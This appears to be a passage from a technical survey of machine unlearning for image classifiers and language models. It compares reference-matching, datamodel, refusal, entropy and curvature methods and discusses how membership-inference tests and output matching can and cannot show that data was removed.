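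Mirlach and colleagues rank the methods by their average gap from the retrained model across four measures: accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and test images, and the attack score. On Tiny-ImageNet, ReGUn had the smallest gap, 3.0 points, and the next best method had 5.9. On CIFAR-10, AMUN, which trains on removed images altered to fool the model, had the smallest gap, 1.5, and ReGUn was second with 2.0.

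ReGUn matches the retrained model less closely on Tiny-ImageNet than the attack score suggests. Its test accuracy was 6.6 points lower, and a simpler attack based only on the loss scored 45.5 against ReGUn and 50.4 against the retrained model. ReGUn also forgot too much when the forget set was only 1% of the data, classifying 52.9% of the removed images correctly, compared with 61.5% for the retrained model. In that setting, SalUn had a smaller average gap to the retrained model.

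### How much the reference contributes

If the CIFAR-10 network had reached its target, it would have given the right class a probability of about 0.1 on removed images while remaining confident on most test images, and the attack score would have been close to zero. The score was 51.0, so the retain-set loss and the short training run must have kept the network far from its target, as they did with Bad Teacher's student in the earlier experiments.

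The fine-tuning row roughly shows what the retain-set loss achieves alone. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning closes about 60% of the distance between the original and retrained attack scores, and ReGUn closes 91%. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning closes 66% and ReGUn closes all of it. The comparison is approximate because Mirlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. It suggests that training on retained data accounts for more than half of ReGUn's improvement and that pushing the removed images toward q accounts for the rest. It doesn't show that q has to come from held-out data.

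Three further experiments suggest that the details of q matter little on these datasets. One replaced the frozen original model with a retrained one, which nobody would have in practice. With 10% of the data removed, the average gap on CIFAR-10 was 2.02 with the retrained reference and 1.99 with the original. On Tiny-ImageNet, it was 3.00 with both. Mirlach and colleagues found that averaging over a batch removes between 88% and 97% of the disagreement between the two reference models on held-out images. Switching models changes q less than drawing a different held-out batch does. This is a good reason to use the original model, but it also means that q contains very little of what makes a retrained model different.

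Another experiment used held-out examples drawn without matching classes. With half of Tiny-ImageNet removed, the average gap rose from 1.34 to 1.82. Most of the other differences were smaller, but with 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, the gap rose from 1.99 to 2.90, though it varied a lot between runs.

They also reduced the size of the held-out set. On CIFAR-10, four or five images did about as well as all 4,500. On Tiny-ImageNet with half the data removed, nine images were too few, leaving a gap of 6.37 compared with 1.42 for the full held-out set. Ninety images reduced the gap to 1.37, even though they cannot cover all 200 classes. This is probably because nine images give a target that favours a few classes, while ninety make it flat enough.

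### A direct comparison with a uniform target

The most direct test would replace q with an exactly uniform distribution and leave everything else the same. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a related method, *RAUL*. RAUL's reference is either uniform or the model's average prediction on a held-out set. It minimises KL(model ‖ reference), whereas ReGUn minimises KL(reference ‖ model).

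RAUL also changes how the forgetting and retention losses are combined to update the weights. Minimizing a fixed weighted sum can reduce one loss while raising the other. RAUL instead uses *UPGrad*, which first adjusts any gradients that conflict. If the retention gradient is (1, 0) and the forgetting gradient is (−2, 1), a step against their average, (−0.5, 0.5), would raise the retention loss. UPGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which leaves (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and averages the results to get (0.1, 0.7). A small enough step against this vector lowers both losses.

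The table gives the gap from retraining for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over the same kinds of measures as in the ReGUn tests.

| Reference | How the losses combine | 10% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Fixed weights | 3.24 | 10.70 |
| Uniform | UPGrad | 2.53 | 6.75 |
| Held-out average | Fixed weights | 2.72 | 9.52 |
| Held-out average | UPGrad | 2.23 | 9.22 |

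UPGrad helped in all four comparisons. With UPGrad, the held-out reference was 0.3 points better than the uniform one when 10% of the data was removed and 2.5 points worse when half was removed. The smaller difference could easily be chance, since individual measures varied by up to 3.5 points between runs. On balanced classes, the held-out average should be close to uniform, so there is little reason to expect a large difference.

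The larger difference depends on a weak retrained model. With half of CIFAR-10 removed, the 18-layer network that Khosrowshahli and colleagues retrained reached only 79.7% test accuracy, while the 18-layer network that Mirlach and colleagues trained reached 90.3%. The uniform version came closer to the weaker network partly because its accuracy fell to 84.8%. The held-out version kept 92.1%, which would have been closer to the stronger network's accuracy.

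Khosrowshahli and colleagues also report that RAUL outperformed every earlier method they tested, but those methods did unusually badly. One of them, fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero, had an average gap of 44 points with 10% removed. Mirlach and colleagues measured a gap of 2.5 for the same method on the same dataset. Some of RAUL's lead therefore probably comes from poor settings for the other methods.

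### Removing all or half of a class

ReGUn's class matching would work against unlearning when a developer removes a whole class. The frozen model recognises held-out images of that class, so a matched reference would train the new model to keep recognising them. Mirlach and colleagues therefore drew held-out images from all classes for these tests.

After ReGUn removed one CIFAR-10 class, the network still classified 3.4% of that class's images correctly, compared with none after retraining. ReGUn's average gap from retraining was 1.7 points, smaller than Bad Teacher's 3.2 and SSD's 12.7 but larger than SalUn's 0.8. ReGUn's target still gives the removed class about a tenth of the probability, which may explain why the network recognizes some of its images. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues avoid this with tilted targets that give the removed class no probability. When Mirlach and colleagues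 removed groups of 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, ReGUn had the smallest average gap, but its attack score was 61.4, compared with 49.8 for retraining.

With half of one CIFAR-10 class removed, the retrained network classified 90.6% of the removed images correctly, ReGUn 94.3% and the original network 100%. ReGUn again had the smallest average gap, narrowly ahead of AMUN. Class matching should have its best chance of resembling retraining here, because every batch contains a single class and the held-out average would favour the correct class. Mirlach and colleagues did not test this, because they used the mixed reference here too.

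### The missing targets in gradient methods

A held-out average sets the same target for an easy picture of a cat as for a hard one. In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) argue that most gradient methods have a similar problem, which they call *missing targets*. Gradient ascent should raise the loss on a removed example only to the level it would have under a retrained model, but this level is unknown and differs between examples. The loss on some retained examples should also rise, because the model learned them partly from similar examples in the forget set.

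SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. In tests of SCRUB, outputs for different images reached the retrained model's at different times, and many then moved past that point, so no single stopping point suited all the images.

*Oracle matching* assumes that a developer has access to a retrained model's outputs but not its weights. The developer fine-tunes the original model to minimise the squared difference from those outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. Training has a natural end because the gradient disappears once the outputs match. In tests on images, this took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while a network trained from scratch needed more than 60% to match the retrained models as well on the forget set. A retain sample equal to about 4% of the dataset was enough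 for the match to extend to most other retained images.

The three-point regression shows why these targets also make training more stable. The retrained weight is 5/6, so the target for an input x is 5x/6, and the error at w = 5/6 is zero on every point. With the true labels, the gradients of the individual points cancel only when added to the penalty's gradient, so a step on one randomly chosen point moves the weight away from the solution. For penalised linear regression with more weights than examples, Georgiev and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of oracle matching with random batches shrinks exponentially. The expected squared error of ordinary gradient descent on the retain set, with random batches and a fixed learning rate, cannot shrink faster than 1/t² after t steps.

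Including the forget set's inputs is also important. In a simulation with 400 weights, 100 examples and 5 removals, less than 0.01% of the necessary change in the weights lay in directions that the retained inputs cover, so matching a retrained model on the retain set alone achieved almost nothing. Ordinary gradient descent could move in the other directions only through the penalty on large weights. With a very strong penalty and no random batches, gradient descent was slightly faster than oracle matching.

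### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Oracle matching needs the model that unlearning is meant to avoid training. Georgiev and colleagues replace it with *datamodels*, which predict a model's output on one input from the list of examples in its training set. The prediction is linear:

output on x after training on S′ ≈ β₀(x) + Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in S′.

The coefficient βᵢ(x) estimates how much including example i changes the output on x. To fit the coefficients, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on random halves of the data, then regressed each network's output on ones and zeros marking which examples it was trained on. They used a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Each input needs a separate regression for every class's logit.

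To remove a forget set F, the developer subtracts its coefficients from the original model's actual output:

target for x = original output on x − Σ βᵢ(x), summed over the examples i in F.

*Datamodel matching* computes these targets for the forget set and a sample of the retain set, then fine-tunes the original model toward them as in oracle matching. The targets are logits, so each example has its own score for every class.

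The linear formula is necessary because the 20,000 trained networks rarely include one that was trained on none of the forget set. About half were trained without a given image, but only about 20 were trained without any of ten given images, and for a hundred images there would almost certainly be none.

A datamodel for the three-point regression shows how inaccurate this approximation can be. Training on each of the eight possible subsets gives an average prediction at x = 1 of 1.571 when the subset includes (1, 4) and 0.533 when it does not. The coefficient for (1, 4) is therefore 1.038, and the target is 1.286 − 1.038 = 0.248. Retraining gives 0.833, so the subtraction removes far too much. This happens because (1, 4) has more influence in small subsets, where fewer other points affect the fit, than in the full dataset.

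This error should be far smaller with 50,000 images, but it may explain why Georgiev and colleagues got slightly better results when they multiplied all the coefficients by about 0.9. The influence function is another way to estimate the coefficients. In the regression, it predicts an output of 0.898 at x = 1, the same as the one-step update, so the predicted change is too small rather than too large.

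The method therefore combines the two families. Like an influence function, it estimates what the removed examples contributed, but to the model's outputs instead of its weights. It then uses the corrected outputs as a reference for fine-tuning, as Bad Teacher and ReGUn do with their own references. Fine-tuning can find suitable weights through many small updates instead of one large Newton step.

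The coefficients also describe how examples affect one another. When the forget set was random, Georgiev and colleagues could predict retrained outputs just as well using only each removed image's effect on itself. This worked much less well when the forget set was a group of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. Those images had supported each other's predictions, so removing them all changed the outputs more than their separate effects suggested. A real deletion request is more likely to resemble such a group than a random sample, for instance when it covers one person's photographs.

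### KLoM and the results

Georgiev and colleagues evaluated the method with a measure called *KLoM*, the KL divergence of margins. A margin measures how strongly a classifier prefers the correct class to the others. For one input x,

KLoM(x) = KL(margins of retrained models ‖ margins of unlearned models).

They estimate the two distributions by training 100 retrained and 100 unlearned networks and sorting their margins on x into 20 bins. Empty bins get a tiny probability to keep the score finite. A score of zero is a perfect match, and the maximum is about 12. Repeating this for many inputs shows whether a method fails everywhere or only on a few examples, so they report the 95th percentile for the forget set, the retain set and unseen images as well as an average.

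KLoM can detect damage that some membership tests miss. A test that only checks whether a model treats removed and unseen examples alike would give a perfect score to a model with the same output for every input. In one experiment, gradient ascent got a nearly perfect score on a strong membership test by lowering accuracy on unseen images by about 20%. KLoM penalises this because the retrained models are accurate. However, KLoM compares only outputs and needs many retrained models.

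The tests used nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Some sets were random and others were groups of similar images. Datamodel matching came close to retraining on all three kinds of data and did better than gradient ascent, SCRUB and gradient descent on the retain set, which often scored worse overall than leaving the model alone. The comparison favoured the older methods in one respect, because Georgiev and colleagues chose the best settings for them separately for each forget set but kept the main settings of their own method fixed.

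| Method | Lowest and highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 across nine forget sets (%) |
|---|---|
| Retraining | 88.3 / 88.5 |
| Datamodel matching | 89.5 / 89.9 |
| Gradient descent on the retain set | 88.4 / 88.5 |
| SCRUB | 81.6 / 88.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.9 / 88.5 |

Datamodel matching was 1.3 points more accurate than retraining on average. The predicted outputs were equally accurate before any change to the weights, so fine-tuning does not seem to be the cause of this gap. The method was also less faithful on a minority of retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reverses some of the original model's overfitting to them.

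### The cost of preparing the targets

The computing times in these comparisons exclude training the 20,000 networks. Georgiev and colleagues argue that a developer does this training only once and can spread the computation over many removal requests. Each network trains on half the data, so training all of them takes about as much computation as 10,000 full training runs. A developer would therefore need to handle roughly 10,000 separate removals before datamodel matching took less computation than retraining each time. Georgiev and colleagues also found that 1,000 networks were enough for effective unlearning, which would lower that number to about 500.

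Another version estimates the coefficients with *TRAK*, an approximation to the influence function that takes about a thousandth of the computation. Its targets were less accurate, but it still clearly outperformed the older methods. Even the most efficient ways of estimating the coefficients take at least about as much computation as training the original model, so this version is also a poor choice for a single request.

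The preparation also raises a privacy problem. About half of the extra networks were trained on any given person's data, and the coefficients are estimated from the networks' outputs. To honour a deletion request fully, the developer would have to delete those networks and might have to re-estimate the coefficients. Repeated removals could also make the coefficients inaccurate, because each removal changes the model they are supposed to describe. Georgiev and colleagues tested only single requests.

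The computation required also rises with the number of possible outputs, because the method fits a separate regression for each class on each input. This is manageable with the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 or the 17 of Living-17. A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens (words or parts of words) at every position in a text, and Georgiev and colleagues say that extending the method to such models will need additional techniques.

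## Reference distributions in language models

Because a language model predicts a token at every position in a text, a removed passage needs a separate reference distribution qₜ at each position t. For a passage of T tokens, training minimises

(1/T) Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ model's prediction from the tokens before t),

or the same divergence in the other order.

At most positions, the right reference distribution is close to the original model's prediction. For example, one of the invented authors in TOFU has a father who was a florist. A model that had never read about this author would still expect "a" after "his father was", and would be unsure only about the occupation. If a method ignores this and penalises the model for predicting "Harry" after "Hello. My name is" in a removed book, the model forgets what "my name is" means (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023, *Who's Harry Potter?*).

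Researchers don't retrain a large language model to check one deletion, because it would take too much compute. TOFU and MUSE (a benchmark built on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books) instead fine-tune one copy of an existing model on all the data and another copy on the data without the forget set. The second copy serves as the retrained model. Results on these benchmarks therefore concern text that the model learned last, and they may not carry over to text from its original training.

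### Removing documents and removing knowledge

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove its report on an election from a model's training data. Other newspapers covered the same election, so a model retrained without the report would still answer correctly when asked who won. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026), the original model scores 64.4 for word overlap with the right answers on MUSE questions about the removed articles, and the retrained model still scores 31.7.

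There is also a proven limit on how closely methods that suppress answers can match a retrained model. If the retrained model would give some set of answers a total probability of ρ, and unlearning lowers that probability to a, the two models must differ by at least ρ − a in the probability they give some event. For example, if the retrained model would guess "florist" one time in ten and the unlearned model says it one time in a hundred, the largest such difference is at least 0.09.

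Removing a fact or a skill is a different aim. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) calls it output suppression, in which the developer lowers the probability of unwanted outputs and changes everything else as little as possible. The forget set only illustrates the unwanted knowledge and need not come from the training data. Retraining without the forget set would not ensure that the knowledge is removed, because thousands of other documents may contain it.

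On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the usual target for unlearning is 25% accuracy, the level expected from random guessing. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 0.2 points. McKinney and colleagues consider random-guess accuracy on WMDP a poor proxy for the quality of unlearning.

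Removing one fact from a model can reduce its accuracy on other facts about the same person. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then removed the occupations of 256 of them. RMU, which pushes the internal representations of removed text toward one random vector, also cut accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%. Their method, PINT, kept it at 97%. PINT trains the model's final representation at each position to be statistically independent of the next token, so it does not force all the representations to be the same.

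### Generic predictions

Eldan and Russinovich asked the right question for each token of the Harry Potter books: what would a model that had never trained on the books predict here? To estimate the answer, they trained a copy of Llama-2-7B further on the books and looked for tokens whose logits rose:

generic = original − α · max(0, reinforced − original).

They set α to 5 and used the token with the highest result as the new label.

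Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.90 after "Harry's best friend is", and the reinforced copy gives "Ron" 0.97 and every other token a lower probability than the original does. If we use log-probabilities as the logits, the formula lowers "Ron" only to 0.86. When the original model already gives a token a probability near 1, more training on the books can hardly raise it, so the formula subtracts little.

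Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second step. They had GPT-4 produce a dictionary of about 1,500 replacements, such as "Jon" for "Harry", used it to rewrite the text, and replaced the original model's predictions on the real passage with its predictions on the rewritten one. After 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero, and the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. A score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and accuracy on common benchmarks dropped by up to about three points. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour.

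These predictions fit a model trained on no text about Harry Potter. A model retrained without the novels would still have been trained on reviews and encyclopedia entries about him, and would be unlikely to call him "a British actor, writer, and director", as the altered model did. Eldan and Russinovich included synthetic discussions and encyclopedia-style entries in the forget set, so they were removing the subject of Harry Potter rather than just the novels. They had no retrained model to compare with the altered one.

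UNDIAL is a simpler method that needs no second model. It lowers the logit of each removed token in the original model's predictions and trains the model to match the result. If the original model gives "florist", "doctor" and "teacher" probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, lowering the logit for "florist" by 5 changes them to 0.06, 0.57 and 0.38. A model that never read the biography could plausibly make these predictions. But UNDIAL also lowers the logit of "a" in "was a", where the original prediction was right.

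### Maximum entropy

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use equal probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position:

(1/T) Σₜ KL(model's prediction at t ‖ uniform).

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the target probability of "a" after "his father was" is about 0.00003. No model that has learned English would assign "a" such a low probability here, whatever it had read about the author. The target matches the predictions of an untrained model, which is Yuan and colleagues' stated aim.

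Yuan and colleagues do not aim to match the retrained model because it often invents answers. When GPT-4o judged the retrained TOFU model's answers about authors the model had never seen, it classed 74% as hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues argue that invented answers about a real person could mislead others or force the person to reveal the truth. This is a good argument against deploying such a model, but because they aim for something else, success at their task is not evidence that a model resembles a retrained one.

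One test compared maximum entropy with NPO, a more stable variant of gradient ascent, for removing what Llama-3-8B knew about 20 real people. Maximum entropy raised the forgetting score from 0.30 to 0.93 and lowered utility on other people from 0.61 to 0.49. NPO raised the forgetting score to 0.68 and lowered utility to 0.21. Accuracy on a trivia test fell from 51% to 49% with maximum entropy and to zero with NPO.

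*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) flattens the probability distribution over only the most likely tokens, because flattening it over the whole vocabulary takes too much computation and is unnecessary in practice. A method described in *Leak@k* (2025) instead lowers entropy, to make the model's answers less varied and unwanted answers less likely. A retrained model would be uncertain at some positions and confident at others, so neither rule can match it throughout a passage.

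PINT has a similar problem if it achieves complete independence. The model would then predict the right next token in TOFU answers only about 1% of the time, while a retrained model would still get many common words right. At moderate strength, PINT produces a model that behaves more like a retrained one. Asked about the florist, the retrained model described the father as a doctor, and the PINT model described him as an actor.

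### Refusals

A developer can instead train the model to refuse by minimising

−log p("I don't know" | question).

For the question about the father's occupation, a refusal target moves all the probability at the first position to "I". The retrained TOFU model's answer instead begins with the author's name and gives a made-up occupation. Cong and colleagues point out that a refusal target is exact only if the retrained model would also refuse. That might be true of a model already trained to say when it doesn't know, but it is not true on TOFU.

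Refusals also spread to questions the model should answer. In Yuan and colleagues' test on real people, ordinary refusal training reduced utility on other people to zero, even with a loss on retained answers. They replaced that loss with

−(1/β) log σ(β log [p(answer | question) / p(refusal | question)]),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β sets the strength. It penalises the model when a refusal becomes likely relative to the correct answer to a retained question. Utility recovered to 0.53, compared with 0.61 originally. The change makes refusals more selective but brings the model no closer to retraining.

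### Logits adjusted with helper models

Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, estimate the retrained model's predictions from two small models. One helper, p, has trained on the forget set, and the other, q, only on the retain set. The large model's logits become

large model + α · (q − p).

Suppose the large model assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "florist", 0.06 to "doctor" and 0.04 to "teacher". For the same words in the same order, helper p assigns 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08, and helper q assigns 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30.

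| α | Florist | Doctor | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

With α = 1, the result is exact if removing the data changes the small model's logits by the same amounts as the large model's. It also preserves grammar, because the two helpers have nearly equal logits for predictions such as "a" after "was". Of the references for language models, this one most plausibly describes a model that was never trained on the text.

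The method can still overshoot. Merchant and Levy give the example of removing knowledge of the 2008 financial crisis from a model to test what decisions it would have made before the crisis. If people at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model that outputs 5% is also wrong. In their tests, α of about 1.5 worked best, and a broad range of settings gave privacy scores statistically indistinguishable from retraining on both TOFU and MUSE. The method was less effective at preventing word-for-word reproduction of news articles. On TOFU, the helpers were the benchmark's own original and retrained models with 1 billion weights, which presupposes that retraining a small model is feasible.

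Running two helper models with 1.3 billion weights each alongside a model with 7 billion weights adds about 37% to the computation. To avoid this, Merchant and Levy trained the large model to imitate the adjusted predictions on the forget set. The resulting single model kept most of the improvement. Because this training changes the original weights, it also addresses an objection from Yuan and colleagues that methods which leave those weights in place do not really delete anything.

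Cong and colleagues' method, *EASE*, instead trains a deletion helper on the forget set and the retained examples most similar to it, and a compensation helper on those retained examples alone. Subtracting the first and adding the second should cancel what they share. Utility on TOFU was 0.63 with the 40 most similar retained examples, but only 0.15 with 40 random ones.

### Results against retrained models

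The table shows Cong and colleagues' results on MUSE news articles. The privacy score is zero for the retrained model, and a large positive or negative score means the removed articles are easy to pick out.

| Model | Word-for-word reproduction | Questions on removed articles | Privacy score | Questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | −98.7 | 55.5 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 0 | 56.0 |
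| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 108.9 | 46.5 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 97.7 | 49.6 |
| EASE | 13.1 | 32.3 | 31.1 | 49.9 |

EASE comes closest to retraining overall. Cong and colleagues count its low reproduction score as a success, although it is seven points below the retrained model's. They also treat lower overlap with the removed answers as better in a test of 232 prompts that each ask about one removed and one retained TOFU author. The overlap was 0.245 for EASE, 0.282 for retraining and 0.315 for ULD, an earlier helper method, so EASE leaked less than ULD but was no closer to retraining.

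Shkabrii and colleagues found a worse trade-off on MUSE news. They tried about 2,400 settings across seven methods and eight tasks, and every method reduced the model's utility by at least a third before the model answered questions about the removed articles as poorly as the retrained model did. One of these methods was NPO, which reduced utility by only 16% in Cong and colleagues' test. Differences in how the models were prepared may explain some of the gap. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that the released MUSE models were trained on raw text, and first fine-tunes both the original and the retrained model on questions and answers.

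The disagreement is larger on TOFU. Its *forget quality* is the p-value of a test that compares how strongly the altered and retrained models prefer true answers to similar false ones. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. Both columns below are for versions of Llama-2-7B with 10% of the authors removed.

| Method | McKinney and colleagues | Cong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with descent on the retain set | 0.0003 | 0.68 |
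| SimNPO, a simplified NPO | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| SOUL, a second-order method | below 0.0001 | 0.67 |
| K-FADE, McKinney and colleagues' method | 0.85 | – |
| EASE | – | 0.65 |

Settings and stopping points probably account for much of the difference, so a ranking from one study is weak evidence. EASE's main advantage in its own study was utility, where it scored 0.64 and gradient ascent with descent scored 0.43. The retrained model scored 0.57, so EASE also differs from it on this measure, although most developers would welcome the higher utility.

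### Returning knowledge and distillation

Knowledge that seems to be gone often comes back when the model trains further. McKinney and colleagues tested three methods that had brought WMDP biology accuracy close to guessing. Brief fine-tuning on related material restored nearly all the lost accuracy. For two of the methods, including RMU, ordinary encyclopedia text was enough. That text could not have taught the model the answers, so they must still have been in the weights.

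A model trained to match a retrained model's outputs can still relearn the removed material quickly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to imitate a model trained only on English. The two models' outputs became nearly identical on both languages, but the first model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

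They therefore propose distilling an already altered model into a fresh student by minimising KL(teacher ‖ student) on ordinary text. In their arithmetic test, the teacher should add and subtract but not multiply. After "7 + 8 =" it gives "15", and the student learns to add. After "7 × 8 =" a maximum-entropy teacher gives every token about the same probability, so the student gets no information about the product. A model never trained on multiplication, however, would probably still write some number. Distillation thus copies the faults of the teacher's reference but removes most of what the old weights still held.

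A full restart takes a lot of computation, so a variant called *UNDO* resets the student only partly:

starting weights = (1 − α) · altered weights + α · β · random weights.

With α = β = 1 the student is entirely new, and with α = 0 it is the altered model. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation. Results on WMDP were weaker. UNDO slowed relearning in a model with 2 billion weights, but general-knowledge accuracy fell by almost five points and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

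### Curvature at the size of a language model

K-FADE is a second-order method that changes the weights w to

w + η (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(forget set),

where η is the step size and λ is the damping. G, the *Gauss-Newton matrix*, is the same kind of curvature matrix as in a network's weight prior, computed here on the retain set. For a change d, the KL divergence there is about ½dᵀGd, so the step raises the forget set's loss as much as possible for a given disturbance of the retained predictions.

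For one layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, G has about 280 trillion entries. K-FADE approximates G with *K-FAC*, which stores two matrices per layer, about 34 million entries in all. K-FAC assumes two things, neither of which is exactly true: that different layers have independent gradients, and that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. G is also nearly singular, so the result needs damping. The derivation treats the network as linear around fully converged weights, and McKinney and colleagues offer no guarantee for real networks.

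Even so, a single step gave a forget quality of 0.87 with 5% of TOFU removed and 0.85 with 10%. But overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell to 0.61 and 0.52, while the retrained models scored 0.98. The model also answered one question about a removed author by repeating "Hina" over and over, whereas the retrained model invented a genre, so a high forget quality does not guarantee that the answers resemble a retrained model's.

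Methods that need less computation keep only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) justifies this by noting that off-diagonal entries are usually smaller by a factor of √n, where n is the number of weights. But each row has about n of them, so together they can be as large as the diagonal entry. In McKinney and colleagues' comparison on a smaller model, diagonal estimates reached high forget quality only by damaging retained predictions much more than K-FAC did.

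Computation is another limit. Fitting the most accurate version of K-FAC took about as long as repeating TOFU's fine-tuning, though simpler versions were faster. K-FADE would compare far better if retraining meant repeating the model's original training. The weights of very large models are also divided among many machines, and *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) points out that simple ways of multiplying by the Hessian then require a lot of data transfer to bring the weights together.

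## What tests can show about removal

Evidence that an approximate method has removed some data usually takes the form of a short argument:

1. A retrained model has no influence from the removed data.
2. The altered model's outputs match a retrained model's.
3. Therefore the removed data no longer influences the altered model.

The claim about retraining holds only if the developer repeats every step that used the removed data. *Forgetting by Rewriting* includes choosing settings among these steps. Suppose a developer chose the strength of a penalty based on the model's score on a validation set, and someone whose data is in that set asks for it to be deleted. If the developer retrains with the old penalty, that person's data still affects the new model.

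Showing that the outputs match is harder, and even a perfect match does not guarantee the conclusion.

### From average accuracy to per-example tests

The simplest test compares a model's average accuracy on the forget set with that of a retrained model. Accuracy ignores most of what a model's outputs contain, as Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification*. They removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from an 18-layer network and looked at the removed images that the network then misclassified. For each image they built a *prediction set* of every label whose probability was above a cut-off, which they chose on 2,000 unseen images so that the set would include the right label about 95% of the time. The true label was still in the prediction set for 58% of the misclassified images after fine-tuning on the retain set, and for 46% after training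 with random labels.

Shi and colleagues call this "fake forgetting", but the figure was 31% even for the retrained network, which had never seen the images. Finding the true label in the prediction set is therefore evidence of leftover influence only if it happens more often than after retraining.

Membership inference uses more of the output. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe it as a game in which an attacker receives the altered model and one example, equally likely to come from the forget set or from data the model never saw. The attacker knows the training and unlearning algorithms and must say where the example came from. If unlearning is perfect, no attacker can do better than guessing.

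Most unlearning papers use what Hayes and colleagues call a *population attack*, which applies the same rule to every example, such as a single cut-off on the loss. Their stronger attack, *U-LiRA*, uses a separate rule for each example. The attacker prepares many reference models. Some are trained on the example and then put through unlearning, and the rest are trained without it. The attacker estimates how outputs on that example vary within each group, then checks which group the target model's output fits better.

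Suppose retrained models give the true label a probability of about 0.9 for photograph A and 0.6 for photograph B, while unlearned models give it about 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B. The average over the two photographs is 0.75 for both sets of models. A population attack that uses only these probabilities gets the same two values from either set, so it can only guess. If individual models vary around these values with a standard deviation of 0.05, a per-example attack with a cut-off at 0.75 is right more than 99% of the time on each photograph. KGA made errors of this kind on conversations, and its average perplexity did not reveal them.

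Hayes and colleagues tested U-LiRA on an image classifier and a language model, and found that population attacks had substantially overestimated the privacy that unlearning provides. Several methods made some removed examples harder to identify and others easier. Two leading methods also increased leakage for more than half of the examples that nobody had asked to remove. One cause is that no single stopping point suits every example, a problem Georgiev and colleagues found with SCRUB. A simple attempt to choose the stopping point separately for each example did not help.

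A successful attack proves that the altered and retrained models differ, but failure proves little unless the attack is close to the best possible one. Hayes and colleagues say that it is difficult to build an attack that is optimal against every unlearning method. Like KLoM, U-LiRA requires many retrained and unlearned models, which takes a lot of compute for large networks.

Output tests also tend to favour methods that train on outputs. Reference matching directly changes the predictions on the forget set, which most tests measure. The ZRF score is the extreme case, since it measures exactly what Bad Teacher trains for. A gradient method changes the outputs only through the weights, so it can score worse even if it has removed more of what the network learned.

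### Identical outputs with the old features inside

Suppose the match were perfect, with the same outputs as a retrained model on every possible input. *Forgetting by Rewriting* proves that the old information could still be there. Let g be a retrained network whose last hidden layer computes the features h_g(x), and let h_f(x) be the original network's features. A wider network can hold both sets of features and compute

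output = V · h_g(x) + 0 · h_f(x) + b,

where V and b are g's output weights and biases. The zero weights keep the old features from affecting the output, so every test based on outputs gives this network the same score as g, including U-LiRA. But a *linear probe*, a simple model trained to read information from a hidden layer, can recover anything from the wider network that it could recover from the original.

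We can build a small version of this network for the three-point regression. One hidden unit computes the retrained model's prediction, 5x/6, and another computes the original model's, 9x/7. The output layer gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0. The network's predictions therefore always match the retrained model's, but anyone who inspects its weights can recover the original model.

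The proof assumes that the network can be wider than necessary. Without spare capacity, the outputs can be enough to determine the weights. In the regression y = wx, a prediction of 5/6 at x = 1 means the weight is 5/6. Similarly, in penalised linear regression on d known features, the outputs on d linearly independent inputs determine all the weights. Deep networks generally have many more weights than they need to produce their outputs, so this exception is of little help for them.

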